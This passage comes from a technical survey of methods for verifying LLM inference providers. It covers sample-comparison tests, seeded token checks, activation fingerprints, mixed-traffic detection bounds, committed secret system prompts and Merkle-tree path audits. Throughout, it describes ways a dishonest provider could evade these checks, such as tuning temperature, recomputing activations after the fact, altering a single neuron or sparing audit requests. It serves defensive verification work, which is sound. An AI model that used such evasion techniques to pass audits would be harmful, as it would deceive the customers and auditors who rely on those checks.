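A provider can defeat the test by adjusting the sampling temperature. On Llama 3.1 8B, honest runs averaged 0.50–0.51 and a 4-bit copy averaged 0.56. Lowering the copy's temperature from 1 to 0.89 made it choose likely tokens more often, which brought its average down to 0.46. The detector flagged only high averages, so it did little better than guessing. A two-sided test would flag 0.46, but the provider could pick a temperature between 0.89 and 1 that gives an average of 0.51. Token-DiFR still detected the copy, whose average margin was 0.04 before the temperature change and 0.05 after it.

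At temperature zero there is no noise to synchronize, so a verifier can already test any provider of an open model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public Llama 3.1 8B services. Groq's score fell between those of the researchers' own bf16 and compressed-cache runs, and Silicon Flow's was close to that of their fp8 run, as expected from its advertised precision. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass such audits by running the promised model only for requests at temperature zero.

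### Comparing samples without a seed

The remaining tests compare a provider's responses with what the promised model usually writes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several responses to each prompt from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model. They count the positions where two responses have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two responses from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions, two from the provider also match at 12, and one from each source match at 10. The test statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. It would be close to zero if the provider and the trusted copy had the same distribution of responses. The statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of the distance between two distributions.

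The verifier estimates how large a value chance alone could produce by repeating the calculation with two sets of trusted responses, or by shuffling the two sides together. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten 50-token responses each and set the false-rejection rate at 5%. The median detection rate across quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%, but the test was much weaker at telling fp16 from fp32. They then tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints, at less than a dollar each, and 11 failed. One or two failures would have been normal if all 31 had served the model they claimed to.

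Cai and colleagues got much worse results from the same kind of test. For smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time. It worked better for larger models, but detection fell to about 5% when only one response in five came from the copy, so the test rejected a cheating provider no more often than an honest one. They used the shuffling method, which Gao and colleagues say can reduce the test's power somewhat, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

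*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one response from the provider per prompt. The verifier generates about 100 responses to the same prompt with its own copy of the claimed model, then scores all 101 by how highly that copy ranked their tokens. If the provider runs the same model, its response is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 101st. A substitute model's responses cluster at one end of the ranking. The requests can look like ordinary traffic because the verifier never repeats a prompt, but the verifier must do far more computation than a single prefill. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test can't reliably distinguish 8-bit copies of the model. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider who knows the method.

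### Newer tests

Several methods from 2026 use very short answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100. Models' choices are biased in different ways. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. The full test has ten such tasks in each of four languages. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate when false rejections and false acceptances are equally common, was 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 task-language combinations, or about 120 one-token answers, it was 10.6%.

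Those figures come mostly from telling unrelated models apart, so they don't show that the test can detect quantization. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering. A provider could recognize the published questions and send them to the promised model. Bruckner replies that the verifier can reword the questions endlessly, but he leaves checking whether rewording preserves the pattern of answers to future work.

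*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that uses models' random numbers and strings to detect a provider who diverts only some requests. IRIS samples trusted copies of the promised model and of likely substitutes, and marks a response as a "tell" if the promised model would rarely produce it. Before contacting the provider, it works out how many queries the audit needs. With 30% of requests diverted, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false rejections. These figures cover only pairs of models whose random answers differ clearly enough. If IRIS has sampled the substitute, it can also name it and estimate the share of diverted requests.

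*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tests which numbers a model can recall at the edge of its knowledge. At a false-rejection rate of 5%, two rounds of questions detected the substitution 95% of the time when the provider diverted at least 22% of requests from Gemini to Kimi-K2, or 55% from Claude Sonnet to GLM-5.

*API-TAIL* checks ordinary responses using the weights of the promised model. The verifier calculates how surprising each response is under that model, subtracts the expected surprise, and divides by the standard deviation. For example, a response with a total surprise of 45 scores 3.5 if the expected value is 24 and the standard deviation is 6. The verifier first adjusts the temperature in this calculation so that the batch's average score is about zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. If the provider only uses a different temperature, every response changes a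 little, and the adjustment removes most of that change. If a substitute model writes one response in ten, a few very unusual responses remain after the adjustment.

A different approach places a hidden mark in the text. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SumMark, which marks the short summaries of reasoning that some services show next to an answer. For each model, an auditor secretly selects about 30% of the vocabulary and trains an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, that makes the model favour those tokens in its summaries. The auditor then counts how many of those tokens a summary contains. SumMark needs the provider's cooperation, and it checks only the summary, so a provider could generate the answer with a cheap model and the summary with the promised one.

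SumMark worked well for detecting swaps between models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. It was less consistent with 8-bit copies, catching at least 91% of them for three models but only 4–45% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, depending on task type. Zhang and colleagues also trained a substitute model to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case the auditor accepted 63% of its forgeries.

| Test | What the verifier needs | Size of one audit | False rejections | Detection |
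|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Samples from a trusted copy with the same settings | About 250 responses from each side | 5% | Median of 77% for quantized or watermarked models |
| Rank test, as adapted in *API-TAIL* | The weights | 200 responses, plus 100 local ones per prompt | At most 0.3% | 0% when 10% of responses come from a substitute |
| Single-token test | Samples from a trusted endpoint | About 120 answers | 10.6% | 89.4%, mostly for unrelated models |
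| IRIS | Samples from the promised model and likely substitutes | Calculated for each pair of models | 1.7% | 85% when 30% come from a substitute, for suitable pairs |
| *API-TAIL* | The weights | 200 responses | At most 6.9% on any of 26 endpoints | 33–100% when 10% come from the main substitute |
| SumMark | The provider's cooperation and a secret key | One summary | 1% | 87–100% for a different model |

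These rates come from different models and different kinds of cheating, so the table can't be used to rank the tests. The *API-TAIL* results vary a lot with the substitute. Diverting 10% of requests from Qwen3.8-27B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was always detectable from 200 short replies. When the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, the detection rate was 33–42% on short replies. On long replies, it was 69% when one company served the older model and 0% when the model's developer served it.

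### The limit for mixed traffic

When a provider diverts only some requests, there is a limit that no test of independent responses can beat. Let P be the promised model's distribution of responses to a prompt and R the substitute's. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ Σ |P(y) − R(y)|,

where the sum covers every possible response y. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no response in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and R give to any event.

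If the provider sends a share a of requests to the substitute at random, the customer's responses come from the mixture Q = (1 − a)P + aR. Then P − Q = a(P − R), so the distance between P and Q is

½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)| = a·d.

A rejection is an event too. With one response, a verifier can therefore reject the cheater at most a·d more often than it rejects an honest provider. With n responses, imagine replacing the honest ones with responses from the mixture one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of rejection by at most a·d, so

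detection rate − false-rejection rate ≤ n·a·d.

Suppose a provider diverts 1% of requests to a substitute model whose output distribution is at distance 0.5 from that of the promised model. Over 20 responses, the distance between the cheating and honest providers' outputs is at most 0.1, so a test that wrongly rejects an honest provider 1% of the time detects the cheating one at most 11% of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time requires at least 188 responses.

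Real tests often need far more answers than the bound. Suppose the verifier asks for a coin flip, and the promised model says "heads" 50% of the time while the substitute says it 70% of the time, a distance of 0.2. If the provider diverts every request, the verifier needs about 90 answers for 95% detection with 1% false rejections. If it diverts 10%, "heads" comes up 52% of the time. The bound would permit 47 answers, but the verifier needs about 9,800. Diverting a tenth as many requests raises the number of answers needed about a hundredfold.

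The number of responses needed rises more slowly if the substitute writes things that the promised model almost never would. Suppose such responses, or tells, make up 1% of the promised model's output and 40% of the substitute's. Diverting 10% of requests to the substitute raises the rate of tells from 1% to 4.9%. A verifier who takes 200 responses and rejects the provider at six or more tells would catch this about 93% of the time, and would wrongly reject an honest provider 1.6% of the time. If the provider diverted only 1% of requests, the same test would catch it about 6% of the time.

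A shared seed helps by increasing d. A few hundred tokens from a 4-bit copy are enough to distinguish it fairly reliably from the promised model, so d is close to 1 for a long seeded response. The seed doesn't change a, so the verifier still has to receive a diverted response by chance. If the provider can recognize audit requests and never diverts them, a is zero for the audit, and checking more responses won't help.

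### Honest providers who differ

The calculation so far assumes that an honest provider's distribution is exactly P, but providers choose their own sampling filters, repetition penalties and default system prompts. In the coin-flip example, if an honest provider's system prompt raised "heads" to 52%, no test of those answers could distinguish that provider from the one that diverts 10% of requests.

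A larger sample would make a test for exact equality more likely to reject this honest provider. With 9,800 answers, the test would reject it 95% of the time. A verifier who looks for *any* difference and keeps increasing the sample will eventually reject nearly every provider.

Text-based tests can tell apart providers that claim to serve the same model. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of such providers, which its developers attribute to quantization and software differences. Bruckner compared 34 such pairs. A threshold that accepted the closest 5% of comparisons between different models would have rejected 10 of these pairs (29%). Some of the providers may have been cheating, but neither result shows how many.

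The designer can instead list the settings that count as honest and make the threshold loose enough for all of them, as with rounding noise. *API-TAIL* does this with 16–19 configurations of the promised model and uses the highest threshold that any of them requires. The test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 3.5% of audits on short replies when the list included repetition and presence penalties, and in 27% when it didn't.

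The longer list weakens soundness. *API-TAIL* calibrated adapted versions of the equality and rank tests on the same list, and neither could detect a provider who diverted 10% of requests. Its own test kept some power because its temperature adjustment removes much of the honest variation before the count. But the list includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the test treats quantization as honest by design, and a customer who paid for 16-bit weights needs a different one. On short replies, it flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits.

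The list also determines which prompts are acceptable. It includes one default system prompt. A provider that added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones, even though it did so openly.

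## Detecting a changed prompt

A provider can change an answer by adding an instruction to the prompt, even if the model, precision and sampling settings are as promised. A verifier can detect the addition because each activation depends on all the tokens before it.

In the attention step, the computer takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 100%. If three earlier tokens have the values 4, 2 and 6 and the weights 50%, 30% and 20%, the average is 3.8. If the provider inserts a hidden token with the value −3 and it receives 10% of the weight, the other weights shrink by a tenth and the average falls to 3.12. The difference spreads to later layers and later tokens, which are computed from the changed number. A verifier who recomputes the activations from the claimed prompt gets 3.8, which doesn't match the provider's 3.12. The hidden text affects only the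 tokens after it, but these always include the answer.

A check can't detect a changed prompt if its result doesn't depend on the prompt. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) have the user mix a few "sentinel" tokens into an encrypted prompt and compare their logits with precomputed ones. The comparison detects even a single step of fine-tuning. But the sentinel tokens attend only to one another, so their logits stay the same whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

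### Three hidden instructions

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC, their fingerprint of the largest activations, against providers that added one of three system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the user's message). For each prompt, the table gives the result closest to an honest run.

| Hidden instruction | Length | Fewest exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend "Jack's vitamin mix" to anyone who asks about health | Several sentences | 95 |
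| Avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | One sentence | 74 |
| "Always praise tacos." | Three words | 67 |

TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint with more than 38 mismatches. All the altered runs exceeded that limit, while honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. The longer instructions produced more mismatches, but this doesn't establish a pattern because there are only three examples and they also differ in content.

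The test prompts covered a wide range of topics, so most answers would not normally mention vitamins or homelessness, but their fingerprints still failed verification. An activation fingerprint can therefore detect hidden text that has no visible effect on the answer.

### Smaller edits and longer contexts

Ong and colleagues expect minor prompt edits to be much harder to detect and leave them to future work. They tested only added instructions, so their results don't cover a provider that changes one word of an agreed system prompt, deletes a sentence from it or drops the early part of a conversation.

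The margin probably shrinks as the edit receives less attention. If the hidden token in the example above received 0.1% of the weight instead of 10%, the average would fall only from 3.8 to 3.793. In bf16, both round to 3.797. A real model computes many thousands of such averages, and some may still differ, but the verifier has to distinguish those differences from rounding noise.

Long contexts make this worse because each token tends to get a smaller share of the attention. Song measured how much attention a provider could skip while staying within rounding error. On Qwen3-4B, a procedure given in advance which earlier tokens had little weight could save 12–15% of the compute at 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000–32,000 tokens. These are upper limits, and skipping a token in some calculations differs from deleting it from the prompt. Still, they suggest that a provider could edit much of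 the text in a long context with little effect on the activations.

Activation-DiFR, the fingerprint based on random projections, detects smaller changes to the weights than TOPLOC does with its fixed thresholds. It may also detect smaller edits to the prompt, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't deliberately change the prompt in any of their controlled tests.

### Activations computed after the text exists

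TOPLOC detected the three instructions because the provider submitted activations from the run that generated the text. A provider could instead generate the answer with the hidden instruction, then run the claimed prompt and the finished answer through the same model in one prefill. Apart from rounding, the resulting activations match those the verifier expects, so an activation check alone accepts them.

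The cost of the extra prefill matters less here than when a provider substitutes a cheaper model to save compute. A provider who inserts advertisements still profits if the advertiser pays more than the prefill costs.

The verifier can also check how likely each submitted token is under the claimed prompt, as Jaghouar and colleagues do for output from volunteers' machines. This would probably expose "Jack's vitamin mix", a phrase the model would hardly ever produce without being told to. It would work less well against the instruction to avoid the topic of homelessness, because an answer that leaves out a topic may contain no unlikely words.

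### What a shared seed adds

With a shared seed, the verifier can check whether the claimed prompt would have produced each token, given the text before it. This test uses only the text, so the provider gains nothing by recomputing the activations afterwards.

Only the tokens that the hidden prompt changed can then serve as evidence. If it changed none, the customer received exactly the text that the claimed prompt would have produced.

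Suppose a hidden instruction changes 1 token in 200. The following estimates are calculated from the noise that Karvonen and colleagues measured in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, not taken from an experiment on prompts. They assume that tokens are independent.

- **The changed tokens were nearly tied with the right ones.** The verifier can only count mismatches. An honest provider mismatches on about 1% of tokens and the dishonest one on about 1.5%, which is two tokens or three in a 200-token answer. To detect the instruction 95% of the time with 1% false rejections, the verifier needs about 7,500 tokens, or 38 answers.
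- **The changed tokens were very unlikely under the claimed prompt.** The verifier counts tokens that its top-k or top-p filter excludes or whose margin is above 2. In honest runs, these made up at most about 6 tokens in 10,000. Ten answers would contain about 1.2 of them from an honest provider and 11.2 from the dishonest one. A verifier that rejects at five or more would wrongly reject an honest provider 0.8% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 99% of the time.

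An instruction about a single topic, such as health, might affect only one answer in 20. In that case, the second test needs about 180,000 tokens to detect the change 95% of the time. A verifier who guessed the topic could ask about health and need far fewer tokens.

The closest experiment to a changed prompt is in *DiFR*, which simulated a bug that made the software pick at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. About half of those picks would have been the right token anyway, so the bug changed roughly 1 token in 200. Token-DiFR's average margin detected the bug from a modest number of tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, but not on the noisier Qwen3-30B-A3B. A hidden instruction changes particular words rather than random ones, so its margins could be larger or smaller than the bug's.

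The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the answer changed. Suppose a customer asks whether to take a supplement, and a hidden instruction changes the first word from "No" to "Yes". The verifier checks each later token against the submitted text before it, so the rest of the answer may match what the claimed prompt would have produced after "Yes". In that case, a 200-token answer has only one mismatch even though the advice is reversed.

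### Changed prompts in tests without a seed

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how changed prompts affect methods that compare samples of text. For five small open models, it kept the weights, sampling settings and template fixed and added a system message to requests that had none. The table shows how many of the five models each test then rejected.

| Added system message | Model equality test | Rank test | Tool-choice test |
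|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues count every rejection as a false positive, because the weights were the right ones. But if the specification includes the prompt, the same rejections are correct detections. Chance probably doesn't explain the equality test's results, since the test accepted all 36 models that the researchers compared with themselves. However, the test used 1,250 responses from each side, and there was one model of the five that it never rejected, even with the longest message.

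Neither text test can distinguish a changed prompt from a changed model. Wang and colleagues' tool-choice test can help. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as four ways to create a calendar event, and compares how often the model picks each one. A short system message seldom affects the choice, so an endpoint that fails a text test but passes the tool-choice test may be running the right model with a different prompt. The endpoint could also be running a quantized copy, because the tool-choice test accepted a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B that both text tests rejected.

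Token counts are an easier clue to check. Many services report how many prompt tokens they processed, and anyone with an open model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) can work out what the number should be. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and found that 44% deviated from the official template. One Llama 3.2 3B endpoint consistently reported 25 extra tokens. Five endpoints reported exactly one extra, which is more likely to be a formatting difference than an instruction. Some reported fewer tokens than the template requires. A dishonest provider can defeat this check by reporting the expected number.

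### Agreeing on the full input

To run a seeded or activation test, the verifier must know every token that entered the model, including the customer's message, the system prompt, template markers, earlier turns and any tool results.

If the two sides use different templates, an honest provider looks like one with a hidden instruction. A threshold loose enough to pass the honest provider may also pass one that adds the taco instruction, which is only four tokens long, because a template mismatch can easily be that large. The templates therefore have to match exactly, including details such as the current date, which some templates insert. In the audit of public services by Karvonen and colleagues, for example, the older template at Cerebras and DeepInfra could have hidden a real difference in the model.

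Song sets out rules that remove the ambiguity:

- The encoding of a request distinguishes a field that is missing from one that is empty. The single-space experiment shows why such details matter.
- The software tokenizes each part of the input separately, so that the end of one part and the start of the next never merge into one token.
- Only the template can produce control tokens. If a customer types something that looks like an end-of-turn marker, the model receives it as ordinary text.

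The provider has to save the exact text of each tool result that the model received, because the verifier often can't reproduce it. A web search, for example, may return something different a minute later. The verifier can use this record to confirm that the model processed the text, but not that the search engine returned it, and Song excludes the truth of tool outputs from his guarantee. A provider could put its advertisement in a made-up search result instead of the system prompt, and every check on the computation would pass. To prevent this, the customer could run the tools itself or require results signed by the tools' operators.

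A similar problem arises when the provider hides part of the earlier conversation, such as the model's reasoning. In Song's design, each response comes with a digest that covers the request, the response, the hidden history and the previous digest. The provider must use the same history in the next turn, so it can't change the hidden history unnoticed. The customer has to keep the latest digest, or the provider could return to an earlier point in the conversation without being detected.

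### Secret system prompts

Many companies keep their system prompts secret. An auditor who has the weights and sees the prompt in confidence can run the same tests as before, but the provider must commit to the prompt before it answers any requests. Otherwise, the provider could later choose a prompt that fits the answer. In the extreme case, it could claim that the secret prompt told the model to repeat a particular text, which would justify almost any output.

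The commitment should include a long random number, called a salt. Without one, an outsider could hash likely prompts and look for a match, which would be easy for something as short as "Always praise tacos." Song also pads the prompt to a fixed length to hide how long it is.

All customers should see the same digest. Otherwise, the provider could use a different prompt for each customer and still pass every check. FlashProve-Next, Song's system, includes the hidden prompts and templates in the model's published identifier, along with the weights. A provider that changes a prompt has to publish a new identifier, so customers can see that something changed.

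A customer who can't see the prompt needs a cryptographic proof that the provider used the committed one. The proof would show that the prompt hasn't changed since the commitment and is the same for everyone with that identifier, but it wouldn't reveal what the prompt contains. A provider that committed to the vitamin instruction from the start would always pass, because recommending the product would be part of the specification.

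A provider may also be able to pass verification after writing the text under a different prompt. Song lists a changed system prompt among the cheats that the commitment blocks directly, which is correct if the provider proves the run that wrote the text. But the provider could write the text with another prompt and then build its record from the committed prompt. Only the changed tokens would break the sampling rule, and FlashProve-Next guarantees detection only when at least half of the tokens break it. By default, it checks 105 randomly chosen tokens per response. If the other prompt changed 1 token in 200, the sample would miss all the changed tokens about 59% of the time. A provider whose proof failed could also try again with new random checks.

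Customers may care less about whether a secret prompt stays the same than about what it can make the model do. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a public guardrail, a program that screens a private agent's responses. Special hardware signs a statement that the guardrail ran, while the agent and its system prompt stay secret. In simulated attacks, verification detected every modified guardrail and every altered response.

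The signed statement doesn't cover the system prompt, which the developer loads after the hardware has recorded the public code, so the developer could change the prompt between two responses without affecting the check. Jin and colleagues also warn that a developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets around it. Even without such an attack, one of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test.

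## Opening random parts of a committed computation

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR require the verifier to run the promised model over the whole text. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which the verifier recomputes only a few of the model's activations and doesn't need a copy of the weights. The prover commits to every activation before learning which ones the verifier will check.

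Each activation comes from one neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. The activation of neuron j is

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i).

The sum covers the neuron's parents, which are the neurons in the previous layer that feed into it. The weight on the connection from parent i is w_ij, and φ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. (Attention steps follow a more complicated formula.)

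The protocol has five steps:

1. Before any requests, someone the verifier trusts computes a digest of the model's weights and publishes it.
2. The prover answers a query, records all the activations, and sends the output together with a digest of the activations.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge. This selects a path, which starts at a random neuron in the output layer, moves to a random parent of that neuron, and continues back to the input.
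4. For every neuron on the path, the prover opens its activation, its parents' activations and the weights that connect them.
5. The verifier checks the opened values against the two digests and recomputes each neuron on the path from its parents. It rejects if any result differs from the claimed activation.

### A Merkle tree with four leaves

Both digests are roots of Merkle trees. Suppose the prover commits to four activations, a, b, c and d, which are the leaves of the tree. With a hash function H, it computes

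- H(a), H(b), H(c) and H(d),
- L = H(H(a), H(b)) and R = H(H(c), H(d)),
- root = H(L, R),

and sends only the root. To open c later, the prover sends c, H(d) and L. The verifier computes H(c), combines it with H(d) to get R, combines L with R, and compares the result with the root. If the prover sends a different value for c, then H(c) changes, and so do R and the final result.

In the version for Llama-2-7B, each leaf is a row of 4,096 activations, so opening one leaf reveals all the parents of a neuron in an ordinary layer.

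The prover must not be able to predict the path before it commits. Some protocols calculate the challenge from the commitment so that the prover doesn't have to wait for the verifier. A cheater can then change one of its false values, compute a new root, and repeat this until the path misses every false value. *Seal, Then Sample*, which samples larger pieces of a computation, measured this attack on GPT-2 at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. At that speed, if 99.9% of challenges would expose a cheater, it needs about 12.5 seconds to find one that doesn't. The challenge should therefore come from the verifier or a public source of randomness, after the prover has fixed a single root for the request.

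### Why the verifier follows a path

Consider a network with two inputs, 1 and 2, two middle neurons, A and B, and one output. The function φ replaces negative numbers with zero. An honest run gives:

- A = 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4
- B = −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1
- output = 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6

A dishonest prover claims an output of 9. If it changes only the output, the check on the output fails, because A and B still give 6. If it also changes A to 7, the output check passes, since 7 + 2 = 9, but the check on A fails because the inputs still give 4. The prover can't change the inputs, because the verifier knows them. A false output therefore always leaves at least one neuron whose value doesn't match what its parents give. In this example, a random path goes through A half the time.

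Anchuri and colleagues also considered checking only one neuron, chosen at random from the whole network, but rejected this simpler test because differences between two models tend to appear only in late layers. If a provider had fine-tuned only the last two of 32 equally wide layers, a randomly chosen neuron would be in an unchanged layer 94% of the time, and the check would pass. A path goes through every layer, so it always includes the changed ones.

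When each neuron's parents are the entire previous layer, following a path is the same as choosing one neuron at random in every layer. The benefit comes from covering all the layers, and the order in which the verifier visits them doesn't matter.

### The soundness theorem

Of the methods that don't prove every step of the computation, this one has the clearest argument for other-model soundness. A theorem reduces the problem to two error rates that a designer can estimate separately.

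Choose one threshold for how far apart two outputs must be to count as different, and another for traces (the full lists of activations). Then define:

- **e1**, the probability, for a random query and substitute model, that the outputs are different but the traces are not.
- **e2**, the probability that the test accepts a trace that is different from the honest one.

The theorem states that a substitute model produces a false acceptance with probability at most e1 + e2.

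The proof splits false acceptances, where the output is different but the test accepts, into two cases. If the traces are not different, this happens with probability at most e1, even if the test accepts everything. If the traces are different, the test accepts with probability at most e2. The total probability is therefore at most e1 + e2. With the paper's example targets of 1% for e1 and 5% for e2, the test accepts a wrong output at most 6% of the time. Using Merkle trees adds only the negligible chance that the prover breaks the hash function.

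The addition is proved, but e1 and e2 have to be measured. Two models with different outputs must have somewhat different traces, because the trace includes the outputs. No theorem establishes how far apart the rest of the activations must be, and Anchuri and colleagues say that such formal guarantees are still missing.

The paper suggests estimating e1 and e2 by running both models on many queries. The designer picks an output threshold, looks only at the queries that exceed it, and sets the trace threshold at the value that 99% of those queries exceed, which makes e1 about 1%. The designer then estimates e2 by running the path test repeatedly on the traces above that threshold. If e2 is too high, the designer tries a larger output threshold. The paper doesn't report values of e1 or e2 for the models it tested.

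### Experiments with substitute models

The experiments instead measured a "separation value" for neurons on random paths:

|φ(Σ w_ij a_i) − φ(Σ w_ij a′_i)|.

Here the w_ij are the promised model's weights, the a_i are its activations, and the a′_i are the substitute's. The value is zero if the substitute's activations have the same effect on the neuron as the promised model's.

Anchuri and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. The lowest values in the table are averages over a path for the classifiers and over one of the 32 blocks of layers for Llama.

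| Promised model and substitute | Test inputs | Lowest separation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog classifier and dog–squirrel classifier | 3,522 dog photos, 50 paths each | 0.070 |
| Two cat–dog classifiers trained on different dog photos | 2,509 photos | 0.081 |
| Two dog-breed classifiers with one breed in common | 26 photos, 250 paths each | 0.089 |
| Llama-2-7B chat version and base version | 25 texts | 0.013 |

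The first two classifiers recognized dogs with 95% and 98% accuracy, so they usually gave the same answer, but their traces differed on every path. The chat version of Llama is a fine-tuned copy of the base version, and their weights differ by only about 5% on average. Separation rose from 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last, with a median of about 0.105.

The evidence for language models is limited to one pair of models and 25 texts, and it doesn't include a quantized copy. Anchuri and colleagues leave quantized models to future work and warn that a cheater might exploit the rounding errors in those models.

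Another problem with the separation value is that the verifier can't calculate it without the honest trace. The verifier can only compare each claimed activation with the value computed from its parents' claimed activations, and the result can disagree completely with the separation value. In the small network above, the prover changed A from 4 to 7 and the output from 6 to 9. The separation value is 3 at the output, where the verifier's check passes, and 0 at A, where it fails.

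The separation values therefore support the claim that different models produce different traces, but they don't measure how often the test accepts a trace from the wrong model. The paper does say that the test never failed when the two models behaved very differently. That is plausible for Llama's base and chat versions, because their weights differ throughout the network and an exact check would detect tiny discrepancies. It is less clear how well the test works when it allows for rounding noise.

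### Attempts to forge a trace

A provider who uses a cheaper model can also try to construct a false trace that fits the promised model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried three general strategies:

- **Searching for a substitute input.** The attacker adjusts the input numerically until the promised model gives the desired output, then submits the activations from that run.
- **Working backwards.** The attacker starts from the output and uses approximate inverses of the weight matrices to calculate earlier activations.
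- **Swapping tokens.** The attacker exchanges the logits of the most and least likely tokens, then searches for early activations that would lead to the new result.

They tried the first two attacks on a three-layer network that identifies iris species from four measurements. When they searched for a substitute input, about 79% of the forgeries had an average separation of at most 0.001 in the last layer, but none did in all three layers. In 120 trials, working backwards never produced a forgery within 0.0001 in every layer. But about 12% of those forgeries came within 0.01 and 73% within 0.1, so a loose tolerance would make this attack much more successful.

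On Llama-2-7B, a search for substitute inputs found no separation below 0.373 in about 3.5 million path evaluations. Token swapping produced smaller separations, with a minimum of 0.031 and an average of 0.041.

These results again depend on separation values. In both attacks on Llama, the promised model computed the later layers from the altered early activations, so those layers would have passed the verifier's checks no matter how far they were from the honest trace. The verifier would probably still have caught the forgeries near the input, where the altered activations don't follow from the real query. But none of the three strategies tried to minimize the number of failed checks.

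### One altered neuron

A prover that can submit anything is hardest to catch when it confines the inconsistency to one place. It can change a single neuron in a layer of width N and run the promised model normally from there on. The later layers are then consistent with the altered neuron, so only the check on that neuron fails, and a random path goes through it with probability at most 1/N. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and therefore leave full soundness for language models open.

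The main layers of Llama-2-7B have a width of 4,096, so one path catches this prover at most 0.024% of the time. With k independent paths, the chance of detection is at most

1 − (1 − 1/4,096)ᵏ.

Setting this equal to 95% gives k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/4,096), or about 12,300 paths. The next table shows how this number grows as the prover causes fewer checks to fail.

| Share of neurons in the layer that fail the check | Paths for 95% detection |
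|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| One in 4,096 | 12,270 |

By the last row, the paths visit about 95% of the neurons in the layer, so the verifier recomputes nearly all of it. Choosing different neurons each time would reduce the number of paths to 3,892, but they would still cover 95% of the layer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a related problem, checking whether someone quantized a published model correctly. If 100 of the 27 million blocks in a 7B model's file are wrong, a verifier needs to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3%, to have a 95% chance of finding an error. With fewer wrong blocks, the verifier has to check more of the file, and with only one, it has to redo nearly the whole conversion.

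For a language model, the output layer is an even easier target. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a prover could raise the logit of one token and face a 1 in 32,000 chance that the path starts there. *Seal, Then Sample* prevents this by always proving the first and last pieces of the computation and sampling only from the middle. The prover can still alter a middle piece and compute the last piece correctly from it. In a test with Llama-2-70B, the protocol proved 3 of the 161 middle pieces, so it would catch a single false piece 1.9% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 95% would take 160 independent audits.

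A designer can instead focus checks on the layers where a change affects the output most, as *TensorCommitments* does. But a prover who knows the rule can alter a layer that the verifier never checks. *TensorCommitments* therefore also has an option to choose layers at random some of the time. This gives every layer some chance of being checked, but it doesn't solve the problem of a single altered value within a layer.

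The 1/N limit also affects the theorem, because the paper's definition of e2 covers every trace that is far from the honest one, including forgeries. Altering a single neuron can change all the later layers, yet the path test accepts the resulting trace at least 4,095 times out of 4,096. The test therefore can't have a small e2 under this definition. The theorem still holds if e2 covers only genuine traces from substitute models, which is all that other-model soundness requires.

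Anchuri and colleagues also say their analysis extends trivially to full soundness for classifiers with two possible answers, because a cheater can only flip the answer. This claim seems too strong, since changing one neuron may be enough to flip it.

### What exact checks do to honest provers

The protocol as written requires exact equality. *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, points out that floating-point inference isn't an exact function of its inputs, so rounding noise alone can make an honest prover fail.

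Checking one neuron at a time helps limit rounding error. The verifier starts from the prover's own values for that neuron's parents, so errors from earlier layers don't build up and only the rounding in a single step matters.

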